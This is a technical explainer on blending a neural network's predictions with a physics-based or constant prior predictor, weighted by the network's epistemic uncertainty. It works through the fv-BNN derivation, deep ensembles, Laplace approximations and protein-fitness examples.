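# Combining a neural network with a prior predictor, weighted by the network's epistemic uncertainty

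## Why combine a neural network with a prior predictor?

Combining a neural network with a prior predictor is a way to make predictions for inputs unlike the network's training data. A prior predictor is any source of predictions that does not come from that data, such as a constant, a formula, a physics simulation, or a hand-written controller. Both make a prediction for every input, and an estimate of the network's uncertainty at that input determines how much weight each prediction gets. *Augmenting Neural Networks with Priors on Function Values* (Nisonoff, Wang and Listgarten, 2022) develops a Bayesian version of this method for problems in biology and chemistry, where measurements are scarce and physics-based predictors already exist.

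Nisonoff and colleagues tested their method on a green fluorescent protein, among other cases. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a mutation here swaps one amino acid for another. Biologists had measured the brightness of 51,714 versions of this protein, some with as many as 15 mutations. Nisonoff and colleagues trained their networks on only 3,000 of these, all within two mutations of the natural protein, and tested the predictions on the rest. Protein engineers are often in this position, because they start from a natural protein and search outward. The network may have to score a protein with ten mutations when no training example has more than two. Rosetta, a program that estimates a protein's stability from biophysics, can score the same protein without any brightness measurements, though only roughly. *PACEvolve++* (2026) still describes this kind of prediction as challenging,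 and includes a benchmark in which models learn from single and double mutants and must predict proteins with three or more mutations.

### Near the data and far from it

A neural network fits well near its data because it is flexible. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Training moves the kinks to where the data bends. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted networks of twelve such units to the curve $x^2$. The error was 0.399 with 5 training points and 0.052 with 150. Most of the gain came from better placement of the kinks, since the number in use rose only from 10 to 12.

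Outside the training data, nothing determines where a ReLU network's predictions should bend, so the last straight piece continues. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that these predictions become almost perfectly linear along any direction from the origin, often as soon as they leave the training range. This extrapolation works if the true function is also linear and the training data cover enough directions. It failed for quadratics, cosines and square roots. Networks with other activation functions did well when the activation resembled the target function. For example, tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh curve. Far from the data, then, the prediction depends heavily on the network's design and much less on evidence about the function.

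A network's predictions far from its training data also depend on chance. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained 100 networks on the same measurements of GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Their predictions agreed closely within two mutations of the natural protein but diverged increasingly further out, where some were too extreme to be plausible. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that the training data leave many of a network's parameters unconstrained. Those parameters keep values that depend on the random start, which does little harm to predictions near the data but a lot to those further away.

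A network's predictions away from its training data aren't entirely arbitrary, though. When Fahlberg and colleagues used their networks to design new proteins and tested the designs in yeast, the success rate was high at five and ten mutations and dropped sharply after that. So a network can still be useful some way past its data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, across eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs such as images and text, predictions tended to drift toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input, which under squared error is the average of the training labels. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network.

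Where this drift happens, the network already has a fallback, but the training set determines it, not the user, and it can be a bad one. For example, lightly mutated proteins often still work, so their average brightness is too high a guess for heavily mutated proteins, most of which don't work.

A physics program or a formula also has errors, but they come from simplifications in the physics or from effects that the formula leaves out. These have no particular connection to which proteins a laboratory happened to measure, so Nisonoff and colleagues expect data-free models to have roughly the same accuracy throughout the input space. *D-LIM*, a study of interactions between genes, draws a similar contrast between neural networks, which people do not normally expect to extrapolate, and mechanistic models, whose parameters can carry over to conditions outside the range used to fit them.

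The prior predictor is expected to be accurate, but this isn't guaranteed. Rosetta's stability scores help identify proteins that will not work, since an unstable protein is more likely to perform badly. Among proteins that Rosetta rates as stable, however, earlier studies found little correlation between the score and how well the protein works. The combination depends on a weaker condition than accuracy, which is that the prior predictor gets worse more slowly than the network as inputs move away from the training data.

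### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Combining the two sensibly requires knowing where the network is likely to be wrong because it lacks data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function the network is learning. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with a coin. Someone who has flipped a coin only a few times has epistemic uncertainty about whether it is fair, which a thousand more flips would nearly remove. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone certain that the coin is fair, because they still cannot predict the next flip. In the protein case, two measurements of the same protein may differ because of laboratory noise, which is aleatoric. The brightness of a protein very different from any the laboratory has measured is uncertain mainly for epistemic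 reasons.

Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that this depends on which data. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, A and B. Outcomes at A are fair coin flips, while the outcome at B is always the same, either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which. The uncertainty at B is epistemic, and one observation there would remove it, but even a million observations at A would not reduce it. Extrapolation in proteins can be partly like this. Measuring more double mutants may reveal little about how ten mutations act together, so anyone who has to predict a ten-mutant now needs information from another source, such as a prior predictor.

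The weighting between the network and the prior predictor should depend only on the network's epistemic uncertainty. Even a perfect model of the underlying function would miss individual noisy measurements, so the noise is no reason to prefer either predictor.

### How a network produces a mean and a variance

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior distribution, which favors weights that fit the data. Each plausible set of weights gives its own prediction for an input. The average of these predictions is the network's mean prediction, and their spread is its epistemic variance. Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it.

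A deep ensemble does this by training several networks separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five. Each network sees the whole training set but starts from different random weights and takes the examples in a different order. For an input $x$, network $m$ outputs a predicted mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a predicted noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. With $M$ networks, the combined mean and variance are

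$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x)$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The first sum in the variance is the average noise estimate, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures how much the networks disagree, which practitioners treat as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 for a protein with two mutations. The mean is 0.80, and the standard deviation, which measures their disagreement, is about 0.014. For a protein with ten mutations, they predict −1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 2.3. The mean of 0.70 looks reasonable, but the standard deviation is about 1.1.

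Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the ensemble as an alternative to Bayesian networks. According to a later paper, *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021), the ensemble's members can be seen as a few samples that approximate the Bayesian average. Nisonoff and colleagues treat ensembles this way in their experiments.

The Laplace approximation needs only one network. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe three steps:

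1. Train the network as usual, with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The result is a single best set of weights, $\theta^*$.
2. Measure how sharply the training loss curves around $\theta^*$, and fit a Gaussian distribution there whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the inverse of that curvature. If changing a weight quickly raises the loss, the data have pinned that weight down and its variance is small. If the loss barely changes, its variance is large.
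3. For a new input $x$, use the trained network's output as the mean and $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$ as the epistemic variance, where $J(x)$ lists how much the output changes when each weight changes a little. For a noisy measurement, add the noise variance.

An input therefore gets a large variance when its prediction depends on weights that the data did not determine precisely. The number of entries in the full curvature matrix is the square of the number of weights, so practitioners simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. Unlike an ensemble, the approximation works on a network that is already trained. David MacKay studied it at length in 1992 and, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) recounts, observed high uncertainty outside the region of the training data.

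### Priors on weights and priors on function values

Physics is hard to put into a Bayesian network's prior because that prior is usually over the weights. Most often it is a Gaussian centered on zero for every weight. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024) say in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* that people use this prior mainly because it makes the computation tractable.

Suppose a biologist believes that the answer for one particular protein is probably 0.3. A network with one hidden layer computes

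$$f(x) = c + \sum_j a_j\,\varphi(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $\varphi$ is the activation function and $a_j$, $b_j$, $c$ and $w_j$ are all weights. If every weight has an independent Gaussian prior centered on zero, the prior mean of $f(x)$ is zero for every $x$. One can center $c$ on 0.3, but this moves the prior mean to 0.3 for every protein at once. To get 0.3 for this protein and 0.9 for another, one needs a particular relation among all the weights together, and a further relation for each protein after that. No single weight corresponds to a belief about a single protein. Many different sets of weights also give the same function, because swapping two hidden units changes nothing. Nisonoff and colleagues conclude that there is in general no way to convert predictions from something like a biophysics program into a prior on weights.

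Weight priors are still informative. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that a simple prior on weights, together with the network's architecture, implies a rich prior over functions, including sensible correlations between similar images. This prior contains some information about which inputs should have similar answers, but doesn't specify the answers.

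A prior on function values states the answers directly. For each input $x$ it gives a mean and a variance:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{\mathrm{fv}}(x),\ \sigma_{\mathrm{fv}}^2(x)\big)$$

For the protein above, the mean might be 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.2. The mean comes from the prior predictor, and the variance sets how much weight the prior gets. Where nobody has a useful belief, the variance can be infinite, so the prior has no effect. In Nisonoff and colleagues' method, the network determines how smoothly the function varies from one input to the next.

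Many other ways to bring beliefs about functions into a Bayesian network use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It has a mean function, which gives the expected values, and a kernel, which gives how related two inputs are. For example, the library *laplax* (2025) combines Gaussian process priors with the Laplace approximation. A biophysics program supplies the mean function but no kernel, so the user still has to find a suitable one. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) describes imposing such priors on Bayesian networks as challenging.

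Sam and colleagues learned a prior on weights from a penalty, such as one on predictions that violate conservation of energy. The penalty could presumably also be the distance between the network's output and a simulator's, which would convert the simulator into a prior on weights. But unlike a prior on function values, their method needs unlabeled inputs on which to evaluate the penalty, and the resulting prior fits only one architecture unless one takes extra steps to transfer it.

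### What can serve as a prior predictor

Prior predictors range from a single number to a large model:

- A constant. Nisonoff and colleagues used zero for protein function, because most heavily mutated proteins do not work.
- An empirical formula. For the solubility of drug-like molecules they used the Solubility Forecast Index, which medicinal chemists devised to estimate solubility from a molecule's physical and chemical properties.
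- A simulator. Rosetta's stability estimates belong here, and *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) uses simulators as a source of priors for Bayesian networks.
- A hand-written controller, such as a rule that pushes a robot arm toward its target with a force proportional to the remaining distance. Its "prediction" is an action.
- A language model's judgment. *Few-shot Protein Fitness Prediction via In-context Learning and Test-time Training* (2025) tests a Gaussian process whose mean function comes from ProGen, a language model for protein sequences, before the process sees any measurements of the protein in question.

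The ProGen example also shows that a large model can be a weak prior predictor. On natural proteins that differ widely from one another, ProGen's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the measured values, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Falling back on such a model can give worse predictions than falling back on a well-chosen constant.

The aim in all these cases is to rely on the network where data support it and on the prior predictor where they do not, with a gradual transition between them. Nisonoff and colleagues average the two predictions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. On their protein and solubility data, this combination predicted better than the network alone.

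The combination works only if the network's epistemic uncertainty rises where its errors rise. If all five networks in an ensemble make the same wrong prediction, the weighted average will stay close to it however good the prior predictor is. If the uncertainty is high everywhere, the average discards the network's good predictions near the training data. The prior predictor also has to be fairly accurate where the network is uncertain, which depends on the problem. Zero, for example, is a reasonable guess for the brightness of a protein with ten random mutations but a bad one for a quantity that keeps growing outside the measured range.

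## How does an uncertainty-weighted average work?

The combined prediction is an average of the network's mean prediction and the prior predictor's, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Statisticians combine independent measurements of a single quantity in the same way. Nisonoff and colleagues derive this average from Bayes' rule by giving a Bayesian neural network a second prior, on function values. They call the resulting model a function-value-prior-augmented Bayesian neural network, or fv-BNN.

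### Deriving the blend

Suppose that each training label is a noisy measurement of an unknown function $f$:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_0^2)$$

Here $\sigma_0^2$ is the aleatoric variance. Given the training data $D$, the goal is a distribution for $f(x)$ at a new input $x$.

The prior on function values is a separate Gaussian at each input, with mean $\mu_{\mathrm{prior}}(x)$ and variance $\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2(x)$, but Bayes' rule requires a distribution over whole functions. Nisonoff and colleagues build one by treating the values at different inputs as independent. The result is a Gaussian process with a diagonal covariance, so its kernel is zero for any two different inputs. A function drawn from it would jump randomly from one input to the next. This is unrealistic for proteins, but the prior only has to represent beliefs about values,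 because the network provides the smoothness.

The network's own posterior over functions, $p_{\mathrm{net}}(f \mid D)$, has no usable formula. Nisonoff and colleagues therefore approximate it with another Gaussian process, $q_{\mathrm{net}}(f \mid D)$, which has a diagonal covariance. They choose the $q$ that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, a measure of how poorly $q$ approximates $p$. This divergence depends on $q$ only through the average of $\log q$ under $p$, and for a Gaussian $q$ that average involves only the mean and variance of $p$. The best $q$ therefore has the same mean $\mu_{\mathrm{net}}(x)$ and variance $\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2(x)$ as the posterior at each input. A deep ensemble or a Laplace approximation already provides both. Most such approximations minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ instead, which is usually easier to optimize but tends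 to capture the posterior's uncertainty less accurately.

The next step combines the two. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood, so Nisonoff and colleagues need the prior $q_{\mathrm{net}}(f)$ that would have led to the simplified posterior. Because the noise is Gaussian, they can run Bayes' rule backwards, and this prior also turns out to be a Gaussian process with a diagonal covariance. They then define a new prior as the product of the two:

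$$p(f) \propto p_{\mathrm{prior}}(f)\; q_{\mathrm{net}}(f)$$

A function is plausible under the product only if both factors make it plausible. Multiplying by the likelihood of the data gives the posterior:

$$p(f \mid D) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{prior}}(f)\; q_{\mathrm{net}}(f)\; p(D \mid f) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{prior}}(f)\; q_{\mathrm{net}}(f \mid D)$$

The product of the last two factors in the middle expression is again proportional to the network's own posterior, so the user can train the network as usual and add the prior predictor afterwards.

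However, $q_{\mathrm{net}}(f)$ is obtained by working backward from a trained network, so it isn't a prior in the ordinary sense. When the values at different inputs are independent, the likelihood affects only the distribution at the training inputs, so at every other input this "prior" is identical to the trained network's posterior. The derivation therefore relies on the modeling choice to multiply the two distributions as well as on Bayes' rule.

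What remains is to multiply two Gaussians at a single input. Apart from constants, the product is

$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{(f-\mu_{\mathrm{net}})^2}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2} - \frac{(f-\mu_{\mathrm{prior}})^2}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2}\right]$$

The exponent is quadratic in $f$, so the product is also Gaussian. Collecting the $f^2$ terms shows that its precision is the sum of the two precisions:

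$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\mathrm{blend}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2}$$

Collecting the terms in $f$ gives the mean. It is easiest to read in terms of the network share $w$, the fraction of the blended prediction that comes from the network:

$$w(x) = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2(x)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2(x) + \sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2(x)}$$

$$\mu_{\mathrm{blend}}(x) = w(x)\,\mu_{\mathrm{net}}(x) + \big(1-w(x)\big)\,\mu_{\mathrm{prior}}(x)$$

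$$\sigma_{\mathrm{blend}}^2(x) = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2(x)\,\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2(x)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2(x)+\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2(x)} = w(x)\,\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2(x)$$

These formulas describe the function value $f(x)$. To predict a new measurement $y$, which will also contain noise, one adds the noise variance at the very end:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{\mathrm{blend}}(x),\ \sigma_{\mathrm{blend}}^2(x) + \sigma_0^2\big)$$

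Nisonoff and colleagues suggest estimating $\sigma_0^2$ from the network's mean squared error on a validation set, which is data held back from training.

### A worked example

Suppose the prior predictor predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1 at every input. The table shows the blend for three outputs of the network.

| Network's prediction | Network share $w$ | Blended mean | Blended standard deviation |
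|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ± 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| 3 ± 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 ± 5 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the network's standard deviation is five times the prior's. The weights depend on squared standard deviations, so the network gets only a twenty-fifth of the prior's weight, and its share is $1/(25+1)$, or about 0.04. Squaring makes the shift from the network to the prior fairly sharp, with the network's share falling from 0.99 to 0.04 as its standard deviation goes from a tenth of the prior's to five times as large.

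The blended standard deviation is always smaller than either original, and it doesn't depend on how far apart the two means are. If the network had predicted 1,000 ± 5 in the last row, the blend would be about 38, which is 38 of the prior's standard deviations from zero, but its standard deviation would still be 0.98. Such a large disagreement suggests that one of the two stated uncertainties is wrong. The blended variance doesn't reflect this disagreement, so a user has to compare the two means separately to detect it.

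### Why noise stays out of the network share

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) separates the epistemic and aleatoric parts of a prediction's variance with the law of total variance. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

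The epistemic term is the spread of the mean prediction across plausible weights, and only this term belongs in $\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2$.

For example, suppose a laboratory measures one protein 100 times, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average of the measurements has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so a network that learns this average has an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.1. With the same prior predictor as before, the network's share is 0.99. If someone adds the noise variance by mistake, $\sigma_{\mathrm{net}}^2$ becomes 1.01 and the share drops to about 0.50, which would pull a well-supported prediction of 2 down to about 1. Even with a million measurements, the share could not rise above one half.

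Noise still affects the share indirectly. If the noise had a standard deviation of 2, the same 100 measurements would determine the average only to within 0.2, and the epistemic variance would be four times as large. Noisy training data should therefore reduce trust in the network by raising its epistemic variance, and more data can offset that increase.

Users have to check which variance their method returns. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) obtains the epistemic variance by subtracting the noise variance from the total. *Predictor-Guided Latent Space Codon Optimization for Maximizing Protein Expression* (2026) splits a deep ensemble's variance into epistemic and noise parts when designing genetic sequences. Some ensembles don't need the split. In *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline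 Biological Sequence Design*, Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues (2026) train networks that each output a single number with no noise estimate, so they treat all the variance between networks as epistemic.

### What happens far from the training data

Far from the data, the blend's behavior depends on how fast the network's variance grows compared with its mean. A ReLU network's output is a weighted sum of the features $\phi(x)$ from its last hidden layer. Along a straight line away from the data, units eventually stop switching on or off, so each feature changes at a constant rate with the distance $r$, and the mean prediction grows linearly. The last-layer Laplace variance is $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the last layer's weights. This is quadratic in the features, so it grows quadratically with $r$. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets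 That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) describes this pattern in Bayesian ReLU networks with finitely many features.

An ensemble of ReLU networks can behave the same way. Each member continues along its own straight line. If the slopes differ, the gaps between the lines grow in proportion to $r$, and the variance in proportion to $r^2$.

Suppose, then, that the network's mean is $ar$ and its standard deviation is $cr$, while the prior mean is 0. The blended mean is

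$$\mu_{\mathrm{blend}} = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2\, a r}{\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2 + c^2 r^2} \;\approx\; \frac{a\,\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2}{c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{r} \quad \text{for large } r$$

The network's prediction grows like $r$, but its share shrinks like $1/r^2$, so the gap between the blend and the prior shrinks like $1/r$. With $a = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}} = 1$, the network predicts 10 ± 5 at a distance of 10 (the last row of the table), and the blend is 0.38. At a distance of 100, the network predicts 100 ± 50 and the blend is 0.04.

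As distance grows, the blend first moves away from the prior and then back toward it. It peaks at a distance of 2, where the network predicts 2 ± 1 and the blend is 1. In general, the peak is at $r = \sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}/c$, where the two variances are equal, and its height is $a\,\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}/(2c)$. If the prior is right about these inputs, the blend is least accurate at this intermediate distance, where the network is already wrong but still has half the weight.

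Quadratic growth in the variance is enough to return the blend to the prior far from the data, but not enough to prevent overconfidence in a classifier. Kristiadi and colleagues studied classifiers, which turn the network's output into a probability for each class. A standard approximation divides the mean output by a quantity that grows like its standard deviation. Both grow linearly with distance from the data, so their ratio settles at a constant, and the classifier can stay overconfident at any distance. In the blend, the network's share falls with the variance rather than the standard deviation, so the blend eventually returns to the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues fix the classifier by adding a Gaussian process whose variance is almost zero near the data and grows cubically further out, which leaves the network's mean unchanged. A blend that used this larger variance would return to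 the prior faster, at a rate of $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the data.

This argument assumes that the network's features keep growing. If there is a direction in which every ReLU unit in the last hidden layer switches off or settles at a fixed output, the variance stops growing in that direction. Other architectures level off by design. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) proves that a network with tanh or sigmoid units and a single input approaches a constant exponentially fast outside its training interval. Each member of an ensemble of such networks would settle at its own constant, so their disagreement would stop growing.

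Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, has a similar effect on ReLU networks. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single layer normalization keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. They also trained ordinary networks, with two layers of 128 units, on a sinusoid, a straight line and a quadratic. The networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of those with it quickly flattened.

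When the network's standard deviation levels off at some value $s$, its share levels off too:

$$w \to \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2}{s^2 + \sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}^2}$$

With $\sigma_{\mathrm{prior}} = 1$ and $s = 2$, the network always keeps 20% of the weight. If its prediction settles at a wrong value of 10 and the prior mean is 0, the blend settles at 2. The worst case is when the network's variance levels off but its mean doesn't, because the blend then includes 20% of an error that grows without limit.

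*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) describes networks whose activation functions, such as sines, make them revert to their original prior away from the data. That prior is implied by the network's weights and is usually centered on zero, so it can pull the blend away from the simulator's prediction. Suppose a simulator predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 1, while the network has returned to 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The blend is then 4, even though the network has no training data near this input, because the combined prior treats the network's default as evidence. Giving the network a wider prior reduces this effect. So does training it on the difference between the labels and the simulator's predictions, which makes its default agree with the simulator.

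The formulas for ReLU networks suggest that variance grows with distance. A later section covers the empirical evidence on whether this is true of real networks.

### The sine example

Nisonoff and colleagues illustrate their method on a function with one input:

$$y = 0.3\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x\right) + 0.4\sin(\pi x)$$

They sampled 1,000 points, using 800 for training and 200 for validation. The prior predictor was the constant 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43 to match the spread of the sampled values. They estimated the network's uncertainty with a Laplace approximation on the last layer only, following *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). That paper proves that for ReLU networks choosing between two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below a fixed limit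 far from the data. The sine example is regression, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly, but the features and the variance formula have the same form.

Both the ordinary Bayesian network and the fv-BNN fit the curve where there were data. Outside that range, the ordinary network's mean moved far from the true function, while the fv-BNN's mean turned back toward zero as the epistemic uncertainty rose.

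The example suits its prior very well. The true function averages zero over each full cycle and stays within about 0.62 of zero, so a prediction of zero is never off by more than that, while a continued straight line can be off by any amount. The fv-BNN still doesn't recover the waves outside the training range. It replaces a large error with a moderate one, which is the best it could do with a constant as its prior predictor.

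Nisonoff and colleagues also tried a deep ensemble on this problem. Its mean predictions were similar to those from the Laplace approximation, but they found that the Laplace approximation gave much better epistemic uncertainty, though they don't report a measurement of the difference. One plausible explanation is that, with 800 points on a single axis, every member of the ensemble learns the same trend at the edge of the data. If the members all continue with similar slopes, their predictions will stay close together for some distance while being wrong. The Laplace variance doesn't depend on differences between separately trained networks. This is only one small example, however, and they used ensembles of five networks for their experiments on proteins and solubility.

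### What the pointwise approximation discards

The derivation assumes that the network's errors at different inputs are independent, but they are correlated. If a network overestimates one protein with ten mutations, it will probably overestimate another that differs from it by a single amino acid. Both ways of estimating uncertainty provide information about these correlations. An ensemble shows whether its members err in the same direction on two inputs. The Laplace approximation, when it treats the network as linear in its weights, gives a full Gaussian process, as *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes, and so provides a covariance for any two inputs. The fv-BNN keeps only the variance at each input.

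This can change even the prediction for a single protein. Suppose the network predicts 10 ± 5 for two similar proteins, A and B, and its errors on them have a correlation of 0.9. The prior predictor gives 0 ± 1 for each, with independent errors. The pointwise blend is 0.38 for both. If $\Sigma_{\mathrm{net}}$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}$ are the two covariance matrices, the full calculation with a prior mean of zero is

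$$\mu_{\mathrm{blend}} = \Sigma_{\mathrm{prior}}\,(\Sigma_{\mathrm{net}} + \Sigma_{\mathrm{prior}})^{-1}\,\mu_{\mathrm{net}}$$

and gives 0.21 for both. The network has in effect made one guess and applied it twice, while the prior predictor provides two separate reasons to doubt it.

But a prior predictor's errors are often correlated too, since a simulator that leaves out some effect will make similar mistakes on similar proteins. If the prior's errors also have a correlation of 0.9, the full calculation gives 0.38 again. The pointwise blend is exact whenever one predictor's error covariance matrix is a multiple of the other's. So ignoring correlations in both predictors' errors can be safer than including them for only one.

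The example also shows why Nisonoff and colleagues use only diagonal covariances. With independent prior errors, the full calculation gives 0.38 for A if A is the only protein included, but 0.21 once B is added. The prediction for one protein would therefore depend on which others were included. For this reason, the product of two general distributions over functions isn't well defined, but a product taken separately at each input is.

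The full product is also hard to compute, because it requires inverting a covariance matrix over all possible inputs. GB1, one of the datasets Nisonoff and colleagues used, varies only four positions in the protein. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, there are 160,000 variants, so the matrix has 25.6 billion entries. They suggest limiting the calculation to the training and test points, but the predictions would then depend on which test points are chosen. They expect that including the covariances might improve their results, but they did not test this.

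Correlations matter most when someone has to choose several inputs together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films out of four to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type is almost certain to enjoy film 1 and the other is almost certain to enjoy film 2, so each of these films has a 50% chance of success. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. A service that looks only at the individual chances picks films 3 and 4, and the viewer dislikes both more than 10% of the time. If it picks films 1 and 2 instead, the viewer will almost certainly enjoy at least one. A laboratory that can test ten proteins and needs only one to work faces a similar choice. If the ten with the best individual predictions are close relatives, they may all fail together.

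Correlations also determine what a new measurement would reveal about other inputs. Measuring the function at $x$ reduces the epistemic variance at another input $x'$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big) + \sigma_0^2}$$

If the covariance is zero, the reduction is zero, so the pointwise approximation implies that measuring one protein reveals nothing about any other. This makes it useless for choosing measurements to improve the predictions that matter. Wang (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, argues that correlations are often more useful than separate variances, and proposes this kind of task for testing Bayesian models. A similar problem arises when choosing a batch of measurements. According to *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (2022), a model with poor joint predictions may select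 the same example repeatedly, because its predictions don't reflect how little a near copy would add.

Good variances at single inputs do not guarantee good correlations. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of a network that produces many alternative predictions for each input. On artificial test functions, the versions were about equally good at predicting one value at a time but differed clearly when predicting several together. The researchers then searched a pool of 46,000 compounds for drugs that block the protein EGFR. The version with the best joint predictions needed a fifth as many rounds as a greedy search to match the potency of the greedy search's best compound. The greedy search was a simple baseline, so this gain doesn't measure the value of correlations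 alone.

The covariances a method provides can also be poor. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* tested joint predictions on randomly generated classification problems. The Laplace approximation did significantly worse than a deep ensemble and a single ordinary network, although its accuracy was comparable. Leaving out the covariances may therefore do little harm when a user only wants one prediction at a time, as Nisonoff and colleagues did.

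## When is this weighting right, and what does a wrong uncertainty cost?

Weighting two predictions by their precisions gives the smallest mean squared error if neither predictor is biased, their errors are uncorrelated, and the variances in the formula match the predictors' actual errors. Real predictors meet these conditions only roughly. The worst failure occurs when the network is far too certain, because the blend can then be much less accurate than the prior predictor alone.

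Let $v_{\mathrm{net}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{prior}}$ be the true error variances, as opposed to the variances $\sigma^2$ that the user puts into the formula. At a single input each error is one fixed number, so these variances describe a group of similar inputs, such as all proteins with ten mutations. The blend's error is $w$ times the network's error plus $1-w$ times the prior's. If the errors are unbiased and uncorrelated, its mean square is

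$$\mathrm{MSE}(w) = w^2 v_{\mathrm{net}} + (1-w)^2 v_{\mathrm{prior}}$$

This is a parabola in $w$. As *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) shows in a short proof, its slope is zero at only one point:

$$w^* = \frac{v_{\mathrm{prior}}}{v_{\mathrm{net}} + v_{\mathrm{prior}}}$$

This is the network share from the last section, with true variances in place of reported ones. The proof uses only means and variances, so the errors don't have to be Gaussian. The share depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so if both reported variances are too small by the same factor, the blended mean is still the best available and only its stated uncertainty is wrong.

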